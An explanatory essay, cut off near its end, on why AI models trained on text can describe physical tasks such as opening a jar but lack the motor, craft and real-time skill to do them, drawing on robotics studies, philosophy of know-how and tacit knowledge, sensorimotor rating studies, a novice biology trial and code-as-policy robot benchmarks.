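# Motor, craft and real-time skills that AI models do not get from text

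## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting written text. People have written about an enormous range of practical tasks, and a model trained on their writing can describe most of those tasks in detail, but that doesn't mean it can do them. Researchers who work on robotics, on software that operates a computer through its screen, and on the theory of intelligent agents all face the question of how much of the ability to do a task comes with the ability to describe it. In the theory of intelligent agents, a well-known thesis about intelligence and goals partly depends on the answer.

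### Opening a jar

Nearly everyone can twist the lid off a jar. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2024) note in *Twisting Lids Off with Two Hands* that toddlers learn to do it early. A model that has learned only from text can still write a good deal about it, including that most lids open anticlockwise and that a new jar resists because the pressure is lower inside than outside, so it helps to prise up the rim. It can also write that hot water expands a metal lid and that a rubber glove improves the grip.

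It can also write instructions. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) contains several sets for the reverse task, a robot closing a jar. One set tells the robot to line its gripper up above the jar, lower it onto the lid without too much force, clamp the lid so that it does not slip, and turn clockwise at a steady speed until "you feel resistance". These instructions are correct, but they leave open how much force is too much, what speed is steady, and which sensor reading counts as resistance. *Haptics of Screwing and Unscrewing for its Application in Smart Factories* (2018) shows how one such number was measured for a related task, turning screws. People repeat the turning motion about 1.3 times a second, and the harder they twist, the harder they tend to push. The paper recommends measuring the ratio of push to twist that people use under the exact conditions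 of the job before setting up a robot to do it.

A robot's controller has to specify all of these points in numbers. In *Grasp2Twist*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot with two arms and two three-fingered hands to open household jars. Its control network outputs 38 numbers, one for each motorised joint, 20 times a second, or 760 numbers a second. Each number shifts the target angle of its joint. Faster, lower-level controllers move the joints towards these targets, running 200 times a second for the hands and 1,000 times a second for the arms. The network's input is the last eight readings of the joints and hands, which cover 0.4 seconds, and a camera-based estimate of the position and size of the jar and lid.

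A hand turning the lid soon reaches the end of its range, so its fingers have to let go, move back and grip again while the other hand keeps the jar still. On a test jar whose lid never came off, the robot did this about 45 times in 30 seconds and rotated the lid roughly three and a half turns.

Letting go of the lid and gripping it again was hard to learn, though it is easy to describe. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. They trained the network on 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at once. Lifting a finger off the lid reduces the reward immediately, and the reward recovers only after the finger has gripped again and the lid is turning. In a comparison of training schedules, regripping emerged in only one of five runs under the initial reward. It emerged in all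 five when Xu and colleagues relaxed the reward partway through training, so that a fingertip could stray 25 millimetres from the lid, instead of 5, without losing reward.

Even holding the jar needed a numerical definition. The arrow from the palm to the jar's centre equals c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + c₃e₃, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the arrows from the palm to the three fingertips. The hand encloses the jar if none of the c's is negative and their sum is at most 1, which means the jar's centre lies inside the pyramid formed by the palm and the fingertips. The robot earned reward for twisting only while each hand enclosed its part of the jar and at least two fingers touched the lid.

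The resulting network is tiny by current standards, with three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. It can open a jar but handles no language, whereas a model trained only on text can describe a jar but not open one.

### Terms

A *text-derived world model* is what a model has learned about how the world works from predicting text. For the jar, it includes the prediction that a lid turned anticlockwise will rise along the thread and come free. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains how such knowledge can arise when nobody trains for it directly. A language model learns which words are likely to come next. When a text describes a situation, then an action, then a result, the model learns to predict results from actions. When a text gives the situation and the aim before the action, the model learns to predict actions. Both kinds of prediction are about as detailed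 as what people write, which rarely includes details such as the angle of a finger joint.

*World model* can also mean anything that predicts how a situation will change when an agent acts. *From Word to World* (2025) tested language models in that role in text environments, where each new state of the world is itself a description. Models trained on enough records of actions and their results kept track of the state over long stretches. Their reliability depended on how complex the environment was and how well the training records covered the behaviour in question. This is good evidence that a language model can predict consequences in words, but the paper did not test whether it can predict physical events, such as when a finger will slip.

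A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into its next action. Kadam and Parsa (2026) write it as π(A | o) in their survey of robot models, *Vision-Language-Action Models*. The o stands for the camera images, the instruction and the robot's sense of its own joints, and A stands for the next few movements. A policy differs from a world model, which predicts what will happen to the lid if the fingers turn but does not produce the turning.

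*Closed-loop control* means acting, observing the result and using it to correct the next action. *Open-loop control* means carrying out a fixed plan without observing the results. Xu and colleagues compared the two by replaying, on the real robot, movements that had already opened the jar in simulation. The replayed movements opened the jar in 18 of 60 trials. The closed-loop policy opened it in 53 of 60, although the camera's estimate of the jar's position was typically off by more than two centimetres. Two years earlier, Lin and colleagues had also found that replay usually failed with a different pair of hands, because the bottle rolled across the fingers and fell. So even a complete and correct record of a successful movement, far more exact than any written instruction, was usually not enough. The difference varied with the jar, however. Replay opened two of the larger containers in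 six out of ten trials each, but never opened a small glass jar. Xu's robot also lifted off the loosened lid open loop without trouble.

A *demonstration* is one recorded example of a task, including the observations and the actions. Typically, a person steers the robot's hands by remote control until the lid is off, while a computer stores the camera and joint readings and every command. Neither of the two jar robots learned from demonstrations. Lin and colleagues avoided them because recording experts is difficult and expensive when a task involves so much contact between fingers and object.

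*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of examples so that it suits a particular robot or task. For example, someone might fine-tune a general robot model on a few dozen recordings of jars being opened.

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. For example, given a picture of a table and the words "open the jar", it would output the next short sequence of arm and gripper positions. Its builders start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data. They hope that knowledge from the web, such as what a jar looks like and which part is the lid, will carry over to physical control.

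*Zero-shot* means attempted without training on, or examples of, a particular thing, which may be a robot, an object or a whole task. Xu and colleagues report zero-shot transfer because their policy went from simulation to the real robot without further training, and the six household containers were new to it. The policy had already trained almost entirely on opening jars. A language model that had never controlled a hand and was asked to open a jar would be making a zero-shot attempt at the task itself, which is a much harder test.

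### Intelligence and goals

The gap between describing and doing affects which jobs AI systems can take on. It also bears on a claim in the theory of AI called the orthogonality thesis. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry last updated in 2025, the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that there can exist "arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal". On this view, intelligence does not push an agent towards humane goals or any others. His usual example is an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

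In the weak form of the thesis, for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated. In Yudkowsky's words, "the agent is as tractable as the goal". A goal is tractable if it is computationally feasible to work out how to achieve it. He therefore excludes goals such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

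He argues from a thought experiment in which aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. They would ask how many paperclips a given policy would produce (a policy here is a whole way of acting, though the robotics definition also fits) and which policy would produce a lot of them. Both are questions of fact, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer them just as well as an agent working for pay.

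A policy π's score against a goal is the sum, over every possible outcome x, of the outcome's probability under the policy, P(x | π), times its value to the agent, U(x). The goal appears only in U, so giving the agent a different goal means changing U and nothing else. The world model supplies P, which stays the same whether the agent wants paperclips, opened jars or happy people.

This works smoothly if P is equally good everywhere. Suppose instead that P comes from text, and that two agents have the same text-derived world model. One wants to write as many persuasive letters about jars as it can, and the other wants to open as many jars as it can. The letter writer can draw on a vast record of what persuades people. The jar opener soon needs to predict what happens when a fingertip presses on a lid at a certain angle, and its world model contains little about that. It can fill the gap with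 practice or someone else's data, but that is extra work the letter writer doesn't have to do. Gaps in a shared world model could therefore make some goals harder to pursue than others, though defenders and critics of the strong form can disagree about whether the extra work counts against it or is just part of the goal's difficulty.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a copy of the entry on an older website, adds that the thesis concerns possible minds in general, that particular architectures may not fit it, and that "agent" does not imply a robot body. A language model that cannot open a jar is therefore evidence about which abilities one way of building agents provides by default, not a counterexample to the weak form of the thesis.

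### Three kinds of skill

What is missing from a text-derived world model differs from skill to skill, and three kinds need separate names.

*Motor control* means producing the right positions and forces, moment by moment, in a body that touches things. The jar robot's 760 numbers a second are an example.

*Craft learned by practice* is skill that people build over many attempts with a material or tool and often find hard to put fully into words. Someone who bottles jam for a living learns how far to tighten a lid so that it seals but a customer can still open it. The work may not need to be done quickly, but learning it takes repetition and a way to find out afterwards which lids leaked.

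*Real-time interaction* is acting before the situation has changed. A jar that slips off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a model that needs a second to respond will miss it, however much it has learned about falling jars. The skill does not require a body, since clicking on a moving target in a video game also depends on responding in time. Speed is a problem for robot models too. RT-2, the first VLA, computed one to three actions a second, according to Kadam and Parsa, and OpenVLA, a widely used open model, computes about six. To compensate, many VLAs predict a short sequence of movements at once, which keeps the arm moving smoothly but does not by itself shorten the delay between an observation and the response.

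Most real tasks mix these kinds, but separating them is useful because they need different remedies. A faster computer would help with the falling jar but not help a model that hasn't learned how hard to squeeze.

### What tests of current models can show

The frontier models of 2026, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, train on images and video as well as text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), accordingly uses "language model" both for systems that handle only language and for those that also process images, computer code and commands to tools. Developers mostly do not disclose what the training data contain, so no test of a frontier model isolates what it learned from text. If such a model guides a robot hand to a jar lid, it may be drawing on videos of people opening jars, or on robot code and robot data that outsiders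 do not know about. If it fails, the cause may be its text-derived world model, its image processing or its speed.

Published robot models are only somewhat better documented. Of the 43 works on robot manipulation that Kadam and Parsa list, 16 give a single count of the robot episodes used in training. Others give only hours, or phrases such as "tens of thousands of hours". Experiments that add one element to a known model and measure the change partly avoid this problem. They deserve more weight than a single score from a model whose training nobody outside the company can inspect.

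## What written instructions leave out of a skill

Philosophers argued about whether an ability could consist entirely of facts long before language models existed. They had to imagine a learner who had all the relevant facts but no practice. A model trained on text comes close to being that learner, so people can now test predictions based on those arguments.

### Ryle's regress

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished *knowing how* from *knowing that* in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In Ryle's view, knowing how to open a jar is a different kind of knowledge from knowing that lids open anticlockwise, and no set of facts amounts to it. He attacked the opposite view as the "intellectualist legend", and philosophers still call its defenders intellectualists.

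His best-known argument is an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several versions, and the simplest, applied to a jar, goes like this:

1. A woman opens a jar. Whoever does something uses know-how, so she uses her know-how for opening jars.
2. If the intellectualists are right, that know-how is knowledge of some fact, for example that a firm anticlockwise turn loosens the lid.
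3. Suppose that people can use a fact only by first bringing it to mind. She then has to bring the fact about lids to mind.
4. Bringing a fact to mind is also something she does, so it takes know-how as well.
5. That know-how is again knowledge of a fact, which she has to bring to mind before using it, and this continues without end.

She would never begin to open the jar. But people do open jars, so at least one premise of the argument must be false. Ryle concluded that the false one was the claim that know-how is knowledge of facts.

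Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, describes the same regress for instructions. Following instructions takes skill, and if that skill were itself a set of instructions, following those would take skill too. For example, someone who tells a robot to turn a lid until it meets resistance could add a sentence on how to recognise resistance, but the robot would then need the skill to apply that sentence. At some point, a sensor reading has to lead to a movement without another instruction in between.

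Intellectualists usually attack the assumption in step 3. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people leaving a room turn the doorknob and push without thinking about it, although they are using their knowledge that this opens the door. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, whose article *Knowing How* (2001) revived intellectualism, also limited step 1 to intentional actions. A clown who falls on purpose uses know-how for tumbling, but a clumsy person who trips doesn't. If facts can come to mind unintentionally, bringing them to mind takes no know-how and the regress stops at step 4. Ryle's defenders answer that people can pick a fact for a situation intelligently or stupidly even when they don't pick it on purpose, and that something still has to explain how they pick well.

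The regress argument therefore doesn't settle the matter. But Ginet's reply assumes a person whose knowledge already affects what her hands do, and a model trained only on text has no such connection between knowledge and hands.

Ryle also thought that people acquire the two kinds of knowledge differently. "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated," he wrote. A person can learn in a second which way a lid turns, but gets better at opening jars gradually.

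### Facts held in a practical way

*Practical Modes of Presentation* (Rusu, 2025) describes Stanley and Williamson's account of know-how, on which x knows how to do F if x knows, of some relevant way w, that w is a way for x to do F. An obvious objection is that this condition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The statement is true, and the beginner believes it. She now knows, of that way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim, but she may still be unable to swim.

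They answer that she has to grasp the fact under a *practical mode of presentation*. A mode of presentation is a way of grasping a fact, and how someone grasps a fact can affect what they do. For example, a man who sees in a shop mirror that somebody's coat is on fire may do nothing until he realises that the coat is his own. On this view, the beginner at the pool grasps the fact about swimming by looking, while a swimmer grasps it practically.

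Many philosophers find the idea of a "practical mode of presentation" obscure. Some complain that it renames the know-how it was supposed to explain. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that such modes do not solve the problem at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* gives a Rylean reply that one can still ask whether a person grasps the fact in the correct mode, which restarts the regress.

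Stanley later tried to do without practical modes. He suggested that the beginner learns only that she could swim that way after training, whereas know-how requires knowing that she could do so in her present physical state. Glick's counterexample is Mary, a skilled swimmer who forgets how she swims, though her body has not changed. If she watches a recording of herself swimming the day before, she learns that she can swim that way right now, but she would still drown. Mary's case suggests that intellectualists need something like a practical mode and must therefore explain what it is.

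The philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares a practical grasp of a task to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations its machine can execute and specifies how to combine them. In Pavese's account, someone with a practical grasp of a task represents it as instructions they can already carry out. "Turn the lid" is such an instruction for most adults, but not for a robot that opened household jars, because its smallest operation was a shift in the target angle of one joint.

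On Ryle's view, a system that has only the facts would be unable to open a jar, and more facts about jars would not help. He could still grant that a language model has some know-how, since it has had a great deal of practice at predicting text and can write well, but that practice is in writing. On the intellectualist view, a system that holds its facts only as descriptions would also fail, but the remedy is different. A follower of Ryle would expect each skill to take its own practice. On Pavese's version of intellectualism, a good enough description could be enough for a new task once the system has the right basic operations.

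A general-purpose model that calls ready-made robot routines comes close to a test of this, but it could not settle the argument alone. If the model succeeds, a follower of Ryle can say that the know-how was in the routines. Stanley and Williamson also allow know-how without ability, as with a ski instructor who knows how to do a stunt that she cannot do herself. In that sense, a language model might know how to open jars without being able to open one.

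### Polanyi's bicycle

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used cycling as an example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. The bicycle then follows a curve, which brings the rider upright again. For a given lean, the faster the bicycle is going, the gentler the curve has to be. If one treats the bicycle and rider as a single leaning rod in a steady turn, the relation is

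1/r = g tan θ / v²

where r is the radius of the curve, θ is the lean from the vertical, v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At a lean of five degrees, a cyclist moving at 3 metres a second needs a curve with a radius of about 10.5 metres. At 6 metres a second, the radius is about 42.

Cyclists obey this rule without knowing it, and learning it doesn't make anyone a better cyclist. Nobody can measure the lean, square the speed and work out the curve in time to stay upright, and the rule leaves out other things that matter in practice. Polanyi called knowledge of this kind *tacit*. A column about language models in Communications of the ACM quotes his best-known summary, "We know more than we can tell."

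A modified bicycle separates understanding from skill even more clearly. Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* describes how friends of Destin Sandlin, who makes science videos, built him a bicycle with a gear that turns the front wheel in the opposite direction to the handlebars. Sandlin was an expert cyclist and fully understood the gear from the start, since it can be explained in a sentence, but he needed eight months of daily practice before he could ride the bicycle. His young son needed two weeks. When Sandlin went back to an ordinary bicycle, he could not ride it at first, though the skill returned after 15 minutes. This is one man's experience, not an experiment.

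The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described skill as developing through a series of levels. Beginners follow explicit rules that ignore the situation, intermediate learners rely on rules less and less, and experts recognise what a situation calls for and act without rules. Hubert, a philosopher, concluded that machines could not become experts, because machines follow rules and experts have no rules to give them. According to Ubiquity, he thought that machine learning would not solve this problem. That now looks wrong as a general claim, because the jar robot learned to regrip a lid without anyone writing rules for it. This is one narrow skill, but the robot learned it through practice, as the Dreyfus brothers said expertise must be learned.

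### Copying a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge among scientists, who write down more of what they do than most people. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had built it first, and descriptions were available in print.

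None of the scientists he studied built a working laser from written sources alone, and none succeeded when their only informant was a go-between who had never built one. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had a working laser, usually for a long time, though such contact was not always enough.

The length of an electrical lead inside the laser mattered. Early builders did not know this, so they could not have written it down, but anyone who copied a working laser closely enough would get the length right by accident.

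The study is good evidence that the written instructions of the time did not transmit the skill, but weaker evidence that no instructions could have. Collins observed a small number of laboratories and could not assign some of them at random to work from paper. The laboratories were also rivals, and visitors to a working laser can ask questions and read unpublished drawings as well as watch. Once somebody discovers that the lead must be short, they can tell others in one line of text.

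Collins later sorted cases like these into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). *Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people haven't put into words because of how they stand in relation to each other. They may be keeping a secret, assume that the reader already knows, or, as with the lead, not realise that it matters. They could write this knowledge down, so more text would supply it.

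*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, and balancing on a bicycle is the usual example. People acquire it through physical practice, which more text does not replace. Collins still thought it could be described. On a small asteroid with weak gravity, a bicycle would fall so slowly that its rider could calculate the right curve from Polanyi's rule and steer by it. By the same reasoning, a machine with fast enough sensors and motors could use the rule on Earth.

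Cycling through traffic also takes *collective* tacit knowledge, such as knowing when a driver's glance means "go ahead". These conventions differ between cities and keep changing. Collins held that people can learn them only by taking part in the society that has them, so neither a text nor a body is enough. The strictest reading of this is hard to reconcile with language models, which learn many social conventions from text. However, they learn these conventions only as people wrote about them up to the date when training ended.

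### Three reasons why text lacks a skill

Collins classified tacit knowledge by what makes it tacit for people. For a system that learns from text, it is more useful to classify it by why the text lacks it, because the reason determines what would help.

Some parts of a skill are missing from the instructions because nobody wrote them down. These include the laser's lead and many details too ordinary to mention. More text fixes this, such as an interview, a better manual or a description written specially for training.

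Sometimes words are too coarse. "Firmly" covers a wide range of forces, and a controller like the jar robot's needs an exact number for every joint. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that the data robots learn from lacks touch in particular. In Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026), Grace Chahyadinata, a Harvard graduate student who has operated on the brains of mice hundreds of times, describes trying to teach an undergraduate where to aim. "Sometimes you just see it," she says. Text can include numbers, and a file could list every joint angle of a successful operation, but that file would be a recording of somebody doing the task, which only someone who can already do it can produce.

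A skill can also depend on a particular body, tool or object. Numbers that are perfect for one hand are wrong for a hand with longer fingers. On Sandlin's reversed bicycle, years of accurate habits led to falls. Chahyadinata navigates by a landmark on the skull that is slightly different in every mouse. The jar robot usually failed when it replayed movements that had worked in simulation. More general text about hands, bicycles or skulls would not have fixed these problems. The learner has to try the actual thing and adjust, or at least measure it.

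Words can teach more of a skill when a teacher is present. Michelle Lee, whose company Medra AI builds robots for laboratories, told Nautilus that she wants scientists to train a robot as they would train an assistant, by watching it work and telling it to stop, try again and go deeper. The instruction "deeper" is useless on paper, but it is often enough when a teacher says it while the tool is in the wrong place, because the learner's current position supplies what the word leaves out. A language model's training text includes many such words, but rarely the situations in which people said them.

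### What text does carry about the body

Text can contain information that no sentence in it states. For example, the words that appear near a noun may show that people mostly smell the thing it names and rarely hear it, even if nobody says so. This weakens the Communications of the ACM column's argument that language models are unlikely to acquire tacit knowledge because they can infer only from what people have written, and people cannot write down what they are unaware of knowing.

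Psychologists can measure some of these traces because they have asked thousands of people to rate how strongly they experience a word's meaning through each sense and through movements of each body part. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to language models for 4,442 English words. (This is not the team that built the jar robot.) One question was how much people experience "flower" through actions of the torso. The team had to reword the instructions to ask about human beings because the models kept replying that they had no body.

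The study measured agreement between people and the model with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the words in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. GPT-4 reached 0.93 for how pleasant a word is, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for movements of the hand and arm. The last two were among its better results for the body.

People also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues asked whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. For features that don't directly concern the senses or movement, such as pleasantness and size, 16 of 28 comparisons showed no sign of lower agreement by the model. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of these were for GPT-4.

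GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 only on text. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the features that people associate most closely with sight, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the advantage. The figure for Gemini's advantage over PaLM was 26 per cent. This suggests that images helped, although GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. Most of the models date from 2023, but Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, a later open model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

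The weak results on movement have two possible explanations. People may describe movements less often than sights or sounds, and understanding movement may depend more on having a body. More text would help with the first problem but not the second.

Later work suggests that, for ratings at least, much of the information is in the text. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings from 378 Mandarin speakers and used simple regression to predict them from word representations derived only from language. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, with better results for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. Chen and colleagues' ratings correlated at 0.623 on average with an earlier study's ratings of some of the same words. The text-based predictions therefore agreed with people's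 ratings about as well as the two groups' ratings agreed with each other, although the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of words.

The Chinese ratings also give some support to the idea that language conveys little about movement. Only 95 of the 3,000 words scored highest on a movement, and 41 of those scored highest on movements of the hand and arm.

Chen's regression may have found what models fail to report because it had human ratings to learn from, whereas Xu and colleagues simply asked the models. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on such ratings. They then measured how closely its arrangement of English words by similarity matched people's. The correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised it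 to 0.577, so most of the improvement carried over between languages. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the match for movement also improved, from 0.105 to 0.345.

Wu and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's ratings matched human ratings least well for sight, with a correlation of −0.08, even though the model accepts images. Training on images therefore does not guarantee human-like ratings of what people see. When they trained the model on questions and answers instead of ratings, its ratings barely improved, so some of the gain from training on ratings may be skill at the rating task rather than a better understanding of bodies that the model could use elsewhere.

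The form of the question matters in other studies too. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that 21 models differ greatly and consistently from people when listing the properties of abstract concepts, but come closer to people when giving ratings. Qiu (2025) is more optimistic and argues that human-like conceptual structure can emerge from language prediction alone, and that it matches people's judgements and patterns of brain activity.

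*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for why models can learn so much from text. The people who wrote the text had bodies, and their writing contains the results of what they saw, touched and did. A model can use those results without having had the experiences. This works best for subjects that people have written about often, accurately and consistently.

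None of these studies tests a skill. A model that rates "kick" high for the leg and low for the mouth has learned something true about kicking, and fine-tuning can teach it more such facts with little extra training. More text therefore seems able to close most of the gap in ratings, but a correct rating still doesn't specify how far to bend the knee.

### Novices in a laboratory

People who learn practical work with a language model's help provide a different test of written advice, because they already have hands and eyes and can practise. If they mainly lack hard-to-find information, the model should help them a lot.

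*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on five biology tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. The only teaching they received was in safety and, for four hours before the random assignment, in using language models. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models, and the other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

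Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small, but so few people finished that the trial could also easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 per cent. With the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

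They therefore pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that access to a language model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it does make a very large average benefit from these models unlikely.

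The group with language models also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step. This is roughly what one would expect if the models mainly supplied information that helped people get started. But not all the failures came from a lack of tacit knowledge. On one task, the models often gave participants wrong details.

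Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some laboratory skills better than text. Since both groups could use YouTube, the trial did not measure how well people do with written help alone.

The strongest evidence that people can learn a craft without a mentor comes from cell culture, one of the five tasks. Experts had expected novices to struggle with it, because people traditionally learn its techniques, and how to judge the cells by eye, from someone who already has the skill. Yet 55.3 per cent of the group without language models succeeded with no mentor. The success rate in the other group was 68.8 per cent, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. These novices had video of other people doing the work, which Collins's laser builders lacked, and they could try as often as they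 liked. For some skills, watching and repeated attempts seem to replace the personal contact that the laser builders needed.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate of what frontier models could do. The participants also could have used the models more fully. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture, so any advice they received about the work in front of them was based on their own description of it.

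## General-purpose models controlling robots

The novices in the laboratory trial could already use their hands and needed only advice. A general-purpose model that controls a robot also needs a source of motor skill, and its results are hard to interpret without knowing who supplied that skill.

### Where the motor skill comes from

A model can choose among skills that a robot has already learned. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives SayCan as an example. To open a jar, the language model in such a system might choose "hold the jar" and then "twist the lid", and a separate network would do the holding and twisting. That network has the motor skill because people collected robot data and trained it.

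A model can also write a program that calls *action primitives*, which are ready-made movement routines such as "grasp object". This approach is known as *code-as-policy*. The program can measure, repeat and branch, for example by turning a lid until a sensor reading passes a threshold. The engineers who wrote the primitives supply the motor skill, but how much varies. A routine that stacks a list of objects in order does nearly the whole task, while one that only calculates joint angles leaves most of it to the model.

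In *direct robot control*, the model writes numerical movement commands itself, with no separate motor network. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) writes this as aₜ ~ π(· | G, Oₜ, hₜ). At turn t, the model π receives the task instruction G, the current camera images Oₜ and the episode's history hₜ, and produces a command aₜ. A typical command consists of seven numbers that give a gripper's position, its orientation and how far it opens.

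Conventional software still works out which joint angles would put the gripper at the requested point, a calculation called *inverse kinematics*, and moves the joints to those angles. The jar robot's network updated its joint targets many times a second, but a general-purpose model controlling the arms directly usually chooses up to 14 numbers for two arms, waits for the arms to arrive, receives new pictures and chooses again. The model decides where and how to grip but does little of the moment-to-moment motor control.

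### Taking the primitives away

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) measured how much code-as-policy depends on its primitives. It tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, including lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and inserting a peg, with 100 trials of each task in each condition. In the easiest condition, the models could call high-level routines and received the exact position of every object. In the second, they kept the routines but relied on position estimates from camera data. The third replaced the routines with the smaller functions inside them, such as one that finds a named object in an image and one that does inverse kinematics. The hardest condition also removed the examples of how to use these functions.

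The average success rate fell at each step, and programs that failed to run explain only part of the fall. In the hardest condition, no model matched the 88.5 per cent success rate of programs that seven of the paper's authors had written with the same functions. The comparison favours the people, who could run and debug their programs beforehand, while each model had one attempt. The models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the newest.

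The models made up much of the loss when they could try again. After each attempt, they could read the program's output and error messages and write another program to continue from there, which helped most of them. Adding the latest camera picture to this text feedback made the results worse, but adding a written description of what had changed in the picture made them better. Fu and colleagues suspect that models rarely learn to reason about code and pictures of physical work together. With written descriptions and several attempts, models using low-level functions could do as well as models using high-level routines with the same feedback.

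These results partly fit Pavese's account of know-how, since better basic operations raised success. But repeated attempts largely made up for poorer operations, and a follower of Ryle could call that practice. The experiment can't show which account is right, because even its low-level functions handled inverse kinematics and found objects in images.

### Coding agents as robot controllers

Later experiments used newer models and gave them less help with perception. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and withholds depth readings, object positions and suggested grasps from the model. The model must pick out matching points in the camera images. Software then computes a 3D position from those points without checking that they are the right ones. The model also decides where to grip, when to try again and when to stop.

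Lyu and colleagues tested nine configurations, each pairing a model with a *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its commands. Of 675 attempts, 184 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 2.7 per cent for the weakest configuration to 73.3 per cent for the strongest, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and completed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once in three tries.

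Claude Opus 5 completed 19 tasks at least once with the study's own harness and 14 with Anthropic's Claude Code, but its overall success rate differed by only four percentage points. Each task began from the same scene every time, so these figures do not measure how well a model would do if the objects were placed elsewhere. Some attempts failed even though the robot reached the position the program had requested. Common difficulties were lining objects up, keeping hold of them and judging whether the task was complete.

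Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, had models write the primitives too. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote most of the tools, such as one for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, with some guidance from people. The researchers then froze the tools and gave them to four models, which chose a new tool after each complete movement. On five tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark of robot manipulation, the models succeeded in 53 per cent of 100 episodes, compared with 18 per cent when they commanded the robot's fingertips directly.

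Much of that gain came from one task, swapping blocks. The models never succeeded at it with direct control, but they succeeded 95 per cent of the time with tools that included a routine for putting a block on a pad and pressing a button. On the other four tasks together, success rose from 22.5 to 42.5 per cent. Each model had only five episodes per task, so results for a single task are rough.

Ge and colleagues also compared two ways of using the same tools. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 24 per cent of episodes when they wrote a whole program in advance, and in 56 per cent when they chose each tool after seeing the result of the last one. The jar robot's closed-loop policy had a similar advantage over replayed movements, on a much shorter timescale.

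A model can also write a program that acts faster than the model can. Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to write a program that plays a simulated piano with two robot hands, which required sending 45 joint commands every 0.05 seconds, or 900 a second. Astra had the musical score, the positions of the keys and, after each attempt, a record of which keys had sounded, but no fingerings or worked solution. The researchers measured the result with F1, which combines how much of the playing was correct with how much of the required music it covered, and equals 1 for a perfect performance.

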